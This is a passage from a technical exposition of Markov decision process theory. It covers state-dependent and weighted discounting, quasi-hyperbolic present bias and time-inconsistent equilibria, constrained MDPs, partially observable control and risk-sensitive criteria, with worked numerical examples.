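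| Cost of leaving the machine idle | Optimal cost from worn | Finite solutions for w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per period | 30 | Only 30 |
| 0 | 0 | Every number up to 30 |
| −1 per period (the owner earns 1) | −∞ | None |

If idling is free, the owner should never pay for disposal, so the optimal cost is zero. The equation also has the solution 30, which is the lowest cost among policies that end the process. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) shows that when costs are nonnegative, the optimal cost J* and the best cost among proper policies are the smallest and largest solutions within a suitable class of functions. When they are equal, the solution in that class is unique. Which of the two one finds depends on how one approaches the undiscounted problem. A small extra charge in every period makes the total cost of idling forever infinite, so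 the optimal cost tends to 30 as the charge shrinks to zero. Discounting leaves the cost of idling at zero, so the optimal cost stays at zero as β approaches one.

If costs can have either sign and some improper policies have finite costs, J* may not solve the Bellman equation. In another example from Bertsekas's book, the controller first chooses between two endless loops at no cost. The running total of costs cycles through 1, −1, 0 in one loop and through −1, 1, 0 in the other. Neither total converges, so Bertsekas defines the cost as the highest level to which the expected total keeps returning, which is 1 for either loop. But if the controller tosses a coin to choose the loop, the two totals cancel on average and the cost falls to 0. In a finite discounted problem, randomising can never lower the cost in this way.

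## What if future costs are not discounted by one constant factor?

The proofs relied on the weights β^t to make distant costs negligible and to make the problem at date 50 a scaled copy of the problem at date 0. Most other discount weights also make distant costs negligible, but the later problem may no longer be a scaled copy of the first, depending on whether the factor varies with the state, the date, or the distance from today.

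### A factor that depends on the state

The discount factor may depend on the current state s, so that next period's costs count β(s) times as much as today's, perhaps because the interest rate moves with the economy. The factor may also depend on the action. Feinberg and Shwartz note in *Mixed Criteria* that this happens when an MDP represents a process whose periods differ in length. If a repair takes three weeks and a production run takes one, all costs after a repair are discounted by β³ instead of β, where β is the weekly discount factor.

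The weight on date t's cost is now the product

B_t = β(s_0) β(s_1) … β(s_{t−1}), with B_0 = 1,

and the Bellman equation becomes J(s) = min over a of { c(s,a) + β(s) Σ P(s'|s,a) J(s') }. By date t the history has already fixed B_t, which multiplies every remaining cost equally. The remaining problem is therefore still a scaled copy of the one that starts in s_t, and the best action still depends only on the state.

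Uniqueness takes more care because some factors may exceed one. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, let the factor follow a random process that the controller can't influence. Let r_n be the largest expected value of B_n over all starting states. Applying the Bellman operator n times multiplies distances by at most r_n, so it is enough that r_n < 1 for some n. Stachurski and Zhang call this condition eventual discounting and show that it gives T exactly one bounded continuous fixed point and guarantees an optimal stationary policy. They compare only stationary policies, but for bounded costs, the earlier cost identity with B_t in place of β^t extends the result to all policies.

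For example, suppose the factor is redrawn each period and is 0.9 or 1.02 with equal probability, so its average is 0.96. Starting from the state with factor 1.02, r_1 is 1.02, so one application of T may increase distances. But r_2 is 1.02 × 0.96, or about 0.979, so two applications reduce them. If every period costs 1, the expected discounted total is 26.5 from the state with factor 1.02 and 23.5 from the other.

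If the two states are permanent, the factor 1.02 applies for ever and the condition fails. A cost of 1 per period then has an infinite discounted total. The Bellman equation J = 1 + 1.02J still has a finite solution, J = −50, but this cannot be the total cost because every cost is positive.

Suppose there are finitely many discount states, and let Q_ij be the probability of moving from state i to state j. Eventual discounting holds exactly when the spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue) of the matrix with entries β_i Q_ij is below one. In the example, the spectral radius is 0.96 when the state is redrawn each period with equal probabilities and 1.02 when the state is permanent. If each state instead persists from one period to the next with probability p, the spectral radius reaches one at p = 41/42, when a spell in either state lasts 42 periods on average.

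Persistence matters because high factors then tend to occur in consecutive periods and compound. In one of Stachurski and Zhang's calculations, the logarithm of the factor fluctuates around −0.05 with strong persistence. The average factor is about 0.95, but the expected product of the factors grows by 0.6% a period, so the condition fails. They also check a published model of monetary policy in which the factor often exceeds one. That model narrowly satisfies the condition, with a spectral radius of 0.9996.

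The condition concerns the average of the products, which can differ greatly from the product on a typical path. Suppose each period's factor is independently 0.5 or 1.6 with equal probability. Then B_t tends to zero on almost every path, because a low draw and a high draw together multiply it by 0.8. But the average factor is 1.05, so with a cost of 1 per period, rare paths with many high draws make the expected total infinite.

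*Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) extends the result to allow a separate factor for each transition between discount states. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) extends it to two-player games with such factors, proving that these games have a value and an equilibrium even when both players can also stop the game.

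If the discount factor depends on the calendar date, the best policy does too. The uniqueness argument in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* holds as long as the product of the largest factors at successive dates tends to zero. The controller has no reason to abandon the plan later, since the factor between years 5 and 6 is the same whether viewed from year 0 or year 5.

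### Two discount factors at once

Some problems combine costs that shrink at different rates. Feinberg and Shwartz give the example of production, where learning lowers one cost while the price of computing power falls faster. If each cost shrinks geometrically, the objective is a sum of discounted costs with different discount factors.

Suppose the machine's owner minimises the sum of the discounted costs at β = 0.5 and β = 0.95, so a cost at date t has weight 0.5^t + 0.95^t. The threshold for repairing a worn machine is β = 15/17, so the owner should always run it with β = 0.5 alone and always repair it with β = 0.95 alone.

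Factoring 0.95^t out of the weights 0.95^t + 0.5^t gives an ordinary discounted problem with β = 0.95, in which the costs at date t are multiplied by 1 + (0.5/0.95)^t. Once the state includes the date, all the earlier theorems apply. A policy is optimal if no change of action at a single date and state would improve it.

Start with late dates, and suppose that the owner repairs at every date after t. The expected cost from worn is then 32.27 at β = 0.95 and 8.73 at β = 0.5. Running the machine once more before repairing costs 2 + βw instead of w, a difference of 2 − (1−β)w. This is an extra cost of 0.387 at β = 0.95 and a saving of 2.364 at β = 0.5. Running at date t is better exactly when

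0.5^t × 2.364 > 0.95^t × 0.387, or 0.526^t > 0.164.

This holds for t = 2, where the left side is 0.277, but not for t = 3, where it is 0.146, or for any later date. So the owner should run at date 2 and repair from date 3 onwards. We get the other rows of the table by fixing these later decisions and working back to dates 1 and 0. All amounts in the table are weighted as seen from date 0.

| Date | Saving from running, β = 0.5 | Extra cost of running, β = 0.95 | Best action when worn |
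|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.02 | 1.03 | Run |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.72 | Run |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.35 | Run |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Repair |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.31 | Repair |

Starting from worn, this policy costs 37.96. Always repairing costs 41.00 and always running costs 44. Repairing with probability 1/2 costs 40.63, the lowest cost of any stationary policy, so every stationary policy is at least 2.6 worse than the best Markov policy. In *Weighted discounted dynamic programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1991) proved that a problem with finitely many states and actions can have no ε-optimal stationary policy for some ε > 0.

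The policy eventually becomes stationary because the largest discount factor comes to dominate. In a finite problem, any action that is not optimal for the largest factor raises the cost at that factor by at least a fixed amount, while the relative weight of the other factors shrinks to zero. If several actions tie at the largest factor, the next largest breaks the tie. A finite problem therefore always has an optimal Markov policy that is stationary from some date on.

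When the second criterion is a long-run average, there may be no optimal policy that settles into a fixed rule. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* studies a weighted combination of discounted and average rewards, and again shows that randomised stationary policies can do better than deterministic ones but worse than policies that change over time. Suppose the machine's owner minimises the discounted cost at β = 0.5 plus the average cost per period. Running the machine until date N and repairing ever after gives a discounted cost of 4 + 4.73 × 0.5^N and an average cost of 4/3. Switching later always lowers the total, but never switching raises the average to 2, so there is no best policy.

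A sum of discount factors also arises when the owner doesn't know the chance of stopping. If the process survives each period with probability 0.5 or 0.95, and both are equally likely at the start, the probability of surviving to date t is (0.5^t + 0.95^t)/2. The best policy is the one in the table, and it changes because the owner learns which survival probability is more likely. If the process has survived to date 3, there is an 87% chance that its survival probability is 0.95, so a repair is now worth its price, and the owner at that date agrees with the original plan.

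Suppose instead that the weights describe the owner's taste, and that at every date the owner gives a cost k periods away the weight 0.5^k + 0.95^k. At date 3, the owner replans and again wants to run the machine three times before repairing it. So an owner who replans every period never repairs the machine, and pays 44 instead of 37.96.

### Present bias

Preferences like these are time inconsistent: a plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Robert Strotz analysed the problem in the 1950s. The model that economists now use most often came from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968, who were writing about how much each generation cares for later ones. David Laibson applied it to a single person in the 1990s. Today's cost has weight 1, and costs in later periods have weights

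bδ, bδ², bδ³, …, with 0 < b < 1.

Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or present bias, the discount factor is bδ between today and tomorrow and δ between any two consecutive later periods. Laibson (2018) illustrates this with b = 1/2 and δ = 1, so today counts twice as much as each later period. When tomorrow comes, it will count twice as much as each period after it. Koopmans's stationarity axiom fails because bringing two plans forward to today can reverse their ranking.

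The name "quasi-hyperbolic" comes from hyperbolic discounting, which gives a cost t periods away the weight 1/(1+kt) for some constant k. These weights fall so slowly that their sum is infinite, so a steady cost has no finite total over an infinite horizon. The quasi-hyperbolic weights avoid this because their sum is finite.

Let b = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, and take a task that costs 10 once, or 2 for each period that the person puts it off. For k ≥ 1, waiting k periods and then acting costs

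2 + 0.6 × (2×0.9 + … + 2×0.9^(k−1) + 10×0.9^k) = 12.8 − 6 × 0.9^k.

| Plan | Cost as judged today |
|---|---|
| Act now | 10 |
| Wait once, then act | 7.40 |
| Wait twice, then act | 7.94 |
| Wait seven times, then act | 9.93 |
| Wait eight times, then act | 10.22 |
| Never act | 12.80 |

Someone with a constant factor of 0.9 would act at once, since waiting one period would cost 2 + 9 = 11. With a constant factor of 0.54, it would be best never to act. The present-biased person wants to wait exactly once. Whether the person follows this plan depends on whether they can commit to future choices in advance, and on what they expect those choices to be.

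If the person can **commit** today to acting tomorrow, the cost is 7.40. This is the best plan as judged today, but it isn't stationary because it prescribes different actions in the same state at dates 0 and 1.

**A naive person** makes the same plan without a binding commitment and wrongly expects to follow it. Tomorrow, acting costs 10 and waiting once more costs 7.40, so the person waits again. The task never gets done. This behaviour is stationary, though never planned, and its actual cost, judged from date 0, is 12.80.

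A **sophisticated** person foresees this and chooses today's action as a best response to what later selves will actually do. Strotz's proposal leads to a game in which the person at each date is a separate player. A policy is an equilibrium if no self gains by changing its own action while later selves follow the policy.

### Equilibria for the task

There are only two deterministic stationary policies, and neither is an equilibrium. If later selves always act, today's self prefers to wait, because waiting costs 7.40 and acting costs 10. If later selves never act, waiting costs 12.80, so today's self prefers to act. Neither policy is an equilibrium for any b between 4/9 and 8/9.

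A randomised stationary equilibrium does exist. Let each self act with probability p while the task is undone, and let V be the expected cost from tomorrow on, discounted by δ alone. For today's self to be willing to randomise, acting and waiting must cost the same:

10 = 2 + 0.54V, so V = 14.81.

But V also satisfies V = 10p + (1−p)(2 + 0.9V), so p = 7/72, or about 0.097, and the person takes more than nine periods to act on average. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, stress that randomising is needed only under time inconsistency.

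Acting every eighth period is another equilibrium. At an acting date, waiting would delay the task by eight periods, at a cost of 10.22, so the self acts. Every other self faces a wait of at most seven periods, at a cost of at most 9.93, so it waits. The cycle can start at any of eight dates. No self does worse under this date-dependent policy than in the randomised equilibrium, where every self's expected cost is exactly 10, and the waiting selves do strictly better.

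A final deadline doesn't remove the cycle. Suppose date N is the last chance to act, after which the charge of 2 continues forever. The self at date N acts, and backward induction shows that the selves at dates N−8, N−16 and so on do too. Whether the person acts today therefore depends on the remainder when N is divided by 8, even if N is in the millions. The turnpike theorem rules this out for a constant discount factor, because the best first decision then stops changing once the horizon is long enough.

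Sophisticated people have a reason to give something up for restrictions on their own future choices. A self who faces a seven-period wait would give as much as 2.53 today for a device that forces action tomorrow. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* uses as its device an asset whose owner must start the sale one period before receiving the money, so the owner can't sell it to satisfy a sudden temptation. Laibson suggests that financial innovation may have lowered saving in the United States by making such assets easier to sell.

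Some problems do have a deterministic stationary equilibrium. In the growth model with logarithmic utility, suppose that later selves save a fixed share of output. The long-run value of capital then has slope D = a/(1 − aδ) in log k, whatever the share. Today's self therefore saves the share bδD/(1 + bδD), and a policy that always saves this share is an equilibrium. With a = 0.3 and the same b and δ, the share is 18%, against 27% without present bias. Equilibria need not be unique. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts that Krusell and Smith found a continuum of them in a growth model of this kind. Theory alone does not determine which one people would follow.

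For the machine with δ = 0.9, always repairing is an equilibrium if b is at least 59/60 (about 0.983), and always running is one if b is at most 14/15 (about 0.933). Between these values, neither is. Lowering b from 1 by less than 2% is therefore enough to stop the optimal policy, always repairing, from being an equilibrium, because repairing has only a small advantage. Kılıç, Canbolat and Güneş (2025), in *Markov decision processes*, compare the actions chosen under exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting in problems of machine maintenance, health behaviour and inventory. The loss from the quasi-hyperbolic choices, measured with exponential discounting, depends mainly on the present bias b.

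### Knowing one's own bias, nearly

Most people are probably neither fully naive nor fully sophisticated. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models a partially naive person, who believes that later selves have a bias b̂ between the true b and 1. This person expects later selves to behave like sophisticated people with bias b̂.

For the task, suppose that the true b is 0.6 but the person believes it will be 0.61 in future. Someone with b = 0.61 would tolerate a wait of only six periods, so the person expects the task to be done within seven. With b = 0.6, waiting seven periods is still better than acting now, so the person waits, and reasons the same way in every later period. The error of 0.01 turns a delay of at most seven periods into an endless one. If the person believed that b would be 0.605, the error would be too small to matter here. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove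 more generally that, in any given situation, a person close enough to full sophistication does not procrastinate for ever, but that for any degree of naivety there is some situation in which the person does.

An extra option can make a naive person worse off, which cannot happen under a constant discount factor. Suppose the person can patch the problem for 3, which reduces the charge from 2 to 1 per period from the next period on. Patching now costs 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.40 and patching tomorrow costs 8.48, so the person patches at once. Suppose the full repair is also available at 10, but the person can do only one of the two jobs. Planning the full repair for tomorrow costs 7.40, less than patching today, so the person waits. The next day the person makes the same plan again, and never does either job.

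O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that the person doesn't learn from repeated failures. They concede that people sometimes do, but suspect that they learn slowly and don't apply the lesson from one task to the next. Endless delay is best treated as an extreme case, because deadlines and experience would normally end it.

### Do people discount this way?

Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, cites studies of animals and humans that suggest roughly hyperbolic discounting. The typical evidence is a preference reversal. For example, with b = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, a person prefers 10 now to 15 in the next period, which is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 15 = 8.1 now, but prefers 15 in eleven periods to 10 in ten. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider the evidence stronger for the general pattern, in which the preference for the earlier date grows as it approaches, than for the hyperbolic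 formula itself.

Such a reversal does not establish time inconsistency if the experimenter asks both questions on the same day. Some of the students Halevy questioned twice made non-stationary choices but stuck to them, and an experimenter who held only one session might have mistaken these choices for present bias. Other students had stationary preferences but changed their minds. Present bias cannot explain this, because a present-biased person applies the same non-stationary weights at every date. Choices between money payments are also hard to interpret, because someone who can borrow and save should choose by the interest rate, regardless of how strongly they prefer early enjoyment.

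Hyperbolic discounting can also result from uncertainty. Suppose that a promised reward may disappear at a constant rate λ, and that the person doesn't know λ but gives it an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging e^(−λt) over that distribution gives exactly 1/(1+kt), so the person discounts hyperbolically when asked today. But as with the machine that may stop, each period the reward survives is evidence that λ is low, and someone who updates on this evidence sticks to the original plan. The same discount curve can therefore come from a time-inconsistent person or from a consistent one who is learning.

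### Proving that equilibria exist, and finding them

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that a randomised stationary equilibrium exists for finitely many states and very general discount functions, provided that rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly enough with the action. They allow randomisation because a deterministic stationary equilibrium may not exist, as in a continuous-time example with two states and a discount function that is the average of two exponentials.

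Their proof first adds a small bonus for randomness, λ times the entropy of the action probabilities. In the task, today's best response to p jumps from acting for certain to waiting for certain as p passes 0.097. If today's self earns the bonus, the jump becomes a continuous curve,

1/(1 + exp((10 − W)/λ)),

where W is the cost of waiting when later selves act with probability p. The curve falls as p rises, so it equals p at exactly one point, which approaches 7/72 as λ goes to zero. In the general problem, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem supplies an equilibrium for each λ, and a limit argument then removes the bonus. For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, Bayraktar and colleagues report an earlier and sharper theorem by Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, which covers more general state spaces and needs at most two actions in each state.

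Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, extend the existence result to countably many states and unbounded rewards, using weighted norms. They also study a method for computing an equilibrium that starts with any policy and repeatedly replaces the current policy with the best response to it. With the bonus and sufficiently strong discounting, the policies converge exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium. Under weak discounting they may not converge, and Cao and Wang give a two-state example in which the equilibrium can be unique while the method ends up alternating between two other policies.

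In the task, the best response to always acting is always waiting, and vice versa, so without the bonus the method alternates forever. A larger λ smooths the best response and helps the method converge, but moves the result further from an equilibrium of the original problem. Cao and Wang's error bound has a term for each effect. The term for the bonus is of order λ(1 + |ln λ|), and the other shrinks geometrically with the number of steps, but more slowly when λ is small.

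*Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) constructs an equilibrium for a continuous-time problem with non-exponential discounting. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues treat each date as a separate decision maker with its own constant discount factor. In the lending model of *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), random discount factors produce present bias, and competitive contracts delay borrowers' utility more than is efficient. This appears to conflict with an earlier model in which present-biased borrowers borrow too much.

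*Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* presents an algorithm that looks for an equilibrium without a model of the transition probabilities. Earlier algorithms for hyperbolic discounting compute the plan that is best from date 0. Bayraktar and colleagues object that later selves would abandon such a plan. The objection applies when the program models a person or replans as it goes. A program that executes the policy computed at date 0 is committed to it, unlike the person with the task, so the date-0 plan is the right one to compute, although its choice of action generally depends on the date.

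## When do constraints, hidden states or risk make memory or randomness necessary?

The optimality proof assumed that the controller chooses freely in each state, sees the state, knows the transition probabilities and cares only about the expected total cost. If one of these conditions fails, the best rule may have to choose actions at random or use information about the past. Often a stationary rule becomes optimal again once the state includes one more piece of information.

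### A limited resource

Suppose there is one state and two actions. Action a costs 1. Action b costs nothing but uses one unit of a scarce resource. The greedy policy always takes b, so its discounted use is 1/(1−β), but the limit on expected discounted use is half that. The only other deterministic stationary policy always takes a and has a discounted cost of 1/(1−β). Choosing between a and b with a fair coin in every period meets the limit exactly and halves the expected discounted cost. No policy within the limit costs less, because cost and use add up to 1 in every period.

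The greedy step of the proof fails here. Whether the controller can take b today without violating the constraint depends on how often it takes b at other dates, so it cannot judge each action separately.

A schedule can sometimes do as well as the coin. At β = 0.5 the limit is 1, and taking b only at date 0 uses 1 and costs 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, the same as the coin. At β = 0.9 the limit is 5, and the controller can approach it by taking b in the first six periods, again at date 11, next at date 71, and so on. Below β = 0.5 no schedule matches the coin. At β = 0.4, for example, the limit is 0.83. Taking b at date 0 would use 1, which exceeds the limit, so the best schedule takes b at every later date instead. This uses 0.67 and costs 1, while the coin costs 0.83.

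Randomised stationary policies are sufficient in every finite problem of this kind, because one can match any policy's occupancy measure and therefore its expected use of every resource. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives this proof and credits the result to Eitan Altman's book on constrained MDPs. Altman's *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* covers countably many states and actions, where the linear programme has countably many variables.

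The policy needs little randomisation. Without constraints, each corner of the set of occupancy measures corresponds to a policy that uses one action per state. Adding M constraints allows at most M extra actions in total across all states, so with one constraint the policy randomises between two actions in at most one state. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) prove this bound for countably many states and compact action sets in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*.

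A constrained problem can become much harder when the policy may not randomize. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit each of N points exactly once and return to the start. The points become states, the links become actions, and each departure from the starting state counts as 1. A deterministic stationary policy has a discounted count of 1/(1−β^N) exactly when it follows such a route. An upper and a lower limit can force the count to equal this number, so deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy meets both limits is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases quickly.

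### Why a price cannot replace the limit

Replacing the limit with a penalty λ for each unit of the resource gives an ordinary MDP, but no value of λ makes the coin toss the only optimal policy. In the one-state example, the controller always takes b if λ is below 1 and always takes a if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 both actions cost the same, so every policy is optimal, including the coin toss and the policy that always takes b and breaks the limit.

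A learning program can still use penalties if it keeps adjusting them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a one-state problem of this kind and finds that the policy settles at the coin toss only if the penalty adapts much faster than the policy. When the policy adapts much faster instead, it keeps swinging between the two extremes.

The remaining budget is more useful than a price. Let y be the discounted use still available, measured from the current date. After an action that uses u units, an average of (y−u)/β is available from the next period on, and the controller can divide this unequally among the possible next states. Some stationary rule is then optimal when the state is the pair (s,y). In the example with β = 0.5 and y = 1, taking b leaves nothing, so the controller takes a from then on. Taking a leaves 2, which is enough to take b forever. Both plans have a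 discounted cost of 1. At β = 0.4 the controller still needs to randomize, but one random choice at date 0 between "always a" and "always b" is enough.

That single toss meets the limit only on average, since the controller uses either nothing or twice the permitted amount. Tossing a coin in every period gives the same mean use with less variation. At β = 0.9, the standard deviation of discounted use is 1.15, compared with 5 for the single toss.

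*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) derives a recursive equation relating a constrained problem to its sub-problems when the controller may use only deterministic stationary policies.

### Haviv's objection

Under a constraint, the best policy can depend on the starting state. With a budget of one discounted repair on average, an owner who starts with a worn machine should repair it with probability 0.15, as calculated earlier. An owner who starts with a good machine will need repairs later and less often, so the same budget allows a repair probability of 14/45, or about 0.31. This owner still uses 0.31 once the machine wears out, although an owner who started with a worn machine would exceed the budget at that probability.

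In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv objects that such policies violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the process reaches. Chong, Miller and Adaska restate his example, which uses long-run averages, in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). With probability 1/2, the process enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the controller does. Otherwise it reaches a fork, where one branch earns 10 per period and the other earns 20 but spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

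Calculated from the start, the higher-reward branch gives an average of 15%, which is above the limit, so the controller must plan to take the other branch. But a controller who starts at the fork can take the higher-reward branch, because 10% is within the limit. Under the original plan, the controller turns down 10 per period because of a misfortune that can no longer happen once it reaches the fork.

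Chong and colleagues reply that the plan is still optimal at the fork if the limit there is the unused part of the original limit. The bad region contributes half of 20%, or 10 percentage points, to the average. This leaves 2.5 points for the fork, which the process reaches half the time, so the limit at the fork is 5%. This limit is again the remaining budget, and Bellman's principle holds once the state includes it.

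They concede that this reply may not satisfy Haviv, and give an example in which the leftover limit is far too loose. Someone wants to keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30% and has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. Without a win, careful spending keeps the share at 20%. A win is so unlikely that what the winner does hardly changes the average, so the optimal plan is to squander the winnings.

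Haviv prefers to require that the limit hold on every path, except for a set of paths with total probability zero. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, but it leaves no feasible policy in Haviv's example, because half of all paths end in the bad region. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to what the decisions can influence. In Haviv's example, this limits the two branches after the fork but not the bad region, so the branch with the higher reward is optimal from both starting points.

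The right version depends on the limit's purpose. A firm with a thousand machines and one repair budget cares about the average, and can sensibly apply a different rule to the machines that start out good. A safety standard that each machine must meet is a limit on every path.

For long-run averages, the choice between limiting the expected cost and limiting the cost on every path also affects whether a good stationary policy exists. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, note that with a limit on the expected average cost, there may be no optimal or even nearly optimal stationary policy. They show that if some policy meets the limit on every path, a nearly optimal stationary policy exists in communicating MDPs, where the controller can get from any state to any other.

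### When the controller cannot see the state

Suppose a cart stands at the left or right end of a track, and the controller can push it left or right but can't see where it is. A push that moves the cart has cost −1, and a push against the wall has cost 1. The controller learns nothing from these costs while the process runs. This is the two-state example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994), with the payoff R set to 1. For β = 0.9, the expected discounted costs are as follows.

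| Policy | Cost from the better starting end | Cost from the worse starting end |
|---|---|---|
| Always push the same way | 8 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each period | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate between right and left | −10 | −8 |
| See the cart and push it across | −10 | −10 |

A policy that always pushes the same way moves the cart at most once, then pushes against the wall forever. Choosing the direction by a fair coin flip moves the cart half the time on average. Alternating directions does better still, because after at most one failed push, every push moves the cart. If the cart starts at the end where the first push fails, alternating still beats the coin flip when β is above 1/2.

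The proof fails because the greedy policy for J* pushes right from the left end and left from the right end, so a controller who can't tell the ends apart can't follow it. The remaining problem still depends on the past only through the cart's position, but now the controller can use the past to learn about that position.

The solution is to replace the state by the belief, the probability b(s) of each state given everything the controller has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives a new belief b'(s') proportional to

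O(o|s') Σ b(s) P(s'|s,a), summed over s,

where O(o|s') is the probability of observing o in state s'. The expected cost of an action is Σ b(s) c(s,a). Both the expected cost and the probabilities of the next belief depend only on the current belief and action, so the beliefs are the states of an ordinary MDP that the controller can observe fully.

With finitely many states, actions and observations, only countably many beliefs can be reached from a given starting belief. Costs are bounded, so the earlier theorem for countably many states gives an optimal stationary policy that chooses actions based on the current belief. Díaz-Infante Velasco, García Gómez and Minjárez-Sosa (2026), in *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations*, credit this reduction to Smallwood and Sondik (1973) and Sondik (1978).

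A push to the right leaves the cart at the right end wherever it started, so if both ends are equally likely at first, one push makes the belief certain. The stationary rule is to push away from the likelier end and to break the initial tie by pushing right. This produces the alternating policy, which costs −9 on average.

The machine gives a case where the belief changes more slowly. Suppose that the owner can't see whether the machine is worn, and that a repair costs 8 and makes the machine good in the next period, whatever its condition. If the machine was good k periods ago and the owner has only run it since, it is worn with probability 1 − 0.8^k. The belief therefore depends only on the time since the last repair. Running the machine for n periods after each repair and then repairing it costs

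[ Σ 0.9^k × 2(1 − 0.8^k) + 8 × 0.9^n ] / (1 − 0.9^(n+1)), summed over k = 0, …, n−1,

starting from a machine known to be good. The minimum is 12.80 at n = 17, when the probability of wear is 97.7%. An owner who keeps no record of past repairs does best never to repair, at a cost of 12.86, and here a coin doesn't help. An owner who can see the wear pays 12.20, so memory recovers only a small part of what the owner loses by not seeing the machine.

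Using beliefs makes the state space much larger. Even with two hidden states, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1. Smallwood and Sondik found that, for finite horizons, the optimal cost is the minimum of finitely many linear functions of the belief, so a computer can store it as a finite list. This is because a fixed plan, which assigns an action to each sequence of observations, has an expected cost that is linear in the belief, and there are finitely many such plans.

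If the hidden state is continuous, the belief is an entire probability distribution. Díaz-Infante Velasco and colleagues study sensors that reveal only the region containing the state, such as an alarm that reports whether a level is above a threshold. Their information state consists of the region and a distribution within it, and they give conditions under which an optimal stationary policy on these information states exists. They also approximate the distributions by histograms and bound the resulting error in the optimal cost.

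A controller without the memory or computing power to track beliefs can use a memoryless policy, which chooses actions from the current observation alone. Singh and colleagues show that the "best" memoryless policy is ambiguous, because improving the policy from one observation can make it worse from another. Suppose two visible states lead to different hidden states that look alike but need opposite actions. Any choice there that helps after one visible state hurts after the other. They propose using the long-run average payoff instead, which gives each policy a single number when the process keeps visiting all the states. Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman for this result and adds that such policies can do fairly well in many problems.

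### Risk aversion that fades with the date

A controller who dislikes risk may minimise the entropic cost

(1/γ) ln E[exp(γZ)], where Z = Σ β^t c(s_t,a_t) and γ > 0.

For small γ, this is roughly the mean of Z plus γ/2 times its variance. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, trace the criterion to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson.

The exponential turns a sum of costs into a product, so past costs multiply every option's value by the same number and do not affect the choice. The date does affect it. If Z' is the remaining cost discounted to date t, it enters the total as β^t Z', and

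(1/γ) ln E[exp(γβ^t Z')] = β^t × (1/(γβ^t)) ln E[exp(γβ^t Z')].

The problem at date t is therefore a scaled copy of a problem with risk aversion γβ^t instead of γ. Discounting makes later gambles smaller, and variance matters less to the controller when gambles are small. The step of the proof that treats the remaining problem as identical to the original one no longer holds.

For example, suppose an owner either pays 1.2 for insurance in each period or faces a bill of 0 or 2 with equal probability, independently of earlier bills. An owner who cares only about expected cost never insures. With risk aversion g, the uninsured bill is as bad as a certain cost of (1/g) ln((1 + e^(2g))/2), which exceeds 1.2 when g is above about 0.411. If γ = 1 and β = 0.9, g is 0.430 at date 8 and 0.387 at date 9, so the owner should insure for the first nine periods and not afterward. If γ is 10, insurance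 is worthwhile for 31 periods, and if γ is below 0.411, it is never worthwhile.

Adding the current risk aversion to the state restores a stationary rule. The Bellman equation becomes

W(s,g) = min over a of { c(s,a) + (1/g) ln Σ P(s'|s,a) exp(gβ W(s',βg)) }.

*Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* uses this equation, stated for rewards, to explain why the optimal policy in a finite problem eventually stops changing over time. For each β, a single stationary policy is optimal for all risk parameters in some interval next to zero, and γβ^t eventually enters that interval.

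An owner who made a new plan at date 9 with γ = 1 would buy insurance again, contrary to the original plan. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) gives an example with two travel routes in which the traveller's preference changes only because time has passed. This inconsistency occurs even though β is constant.

One can avoid it by applying the risk adjustment one period at a time:

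(TJ)(s) = min over a of { c(s,a) + (β/γ) ln Σ P(s'|s,a) exp(γJ(s')) }.

This operator satisfies Blackwell's two conditions, so it is a contraction, and the greedy policy for its fixed point is stationary. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that this recursive approach guarantees a stationary, deterministic optimal policy. But the fixed point is not the entropic cost of the discounted total. Someone who cares about the distribution of the total, such as a firm that must set aside one sum now for all future bills, should accept the date-dependent rule and stick to it.

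### The worst outcomes

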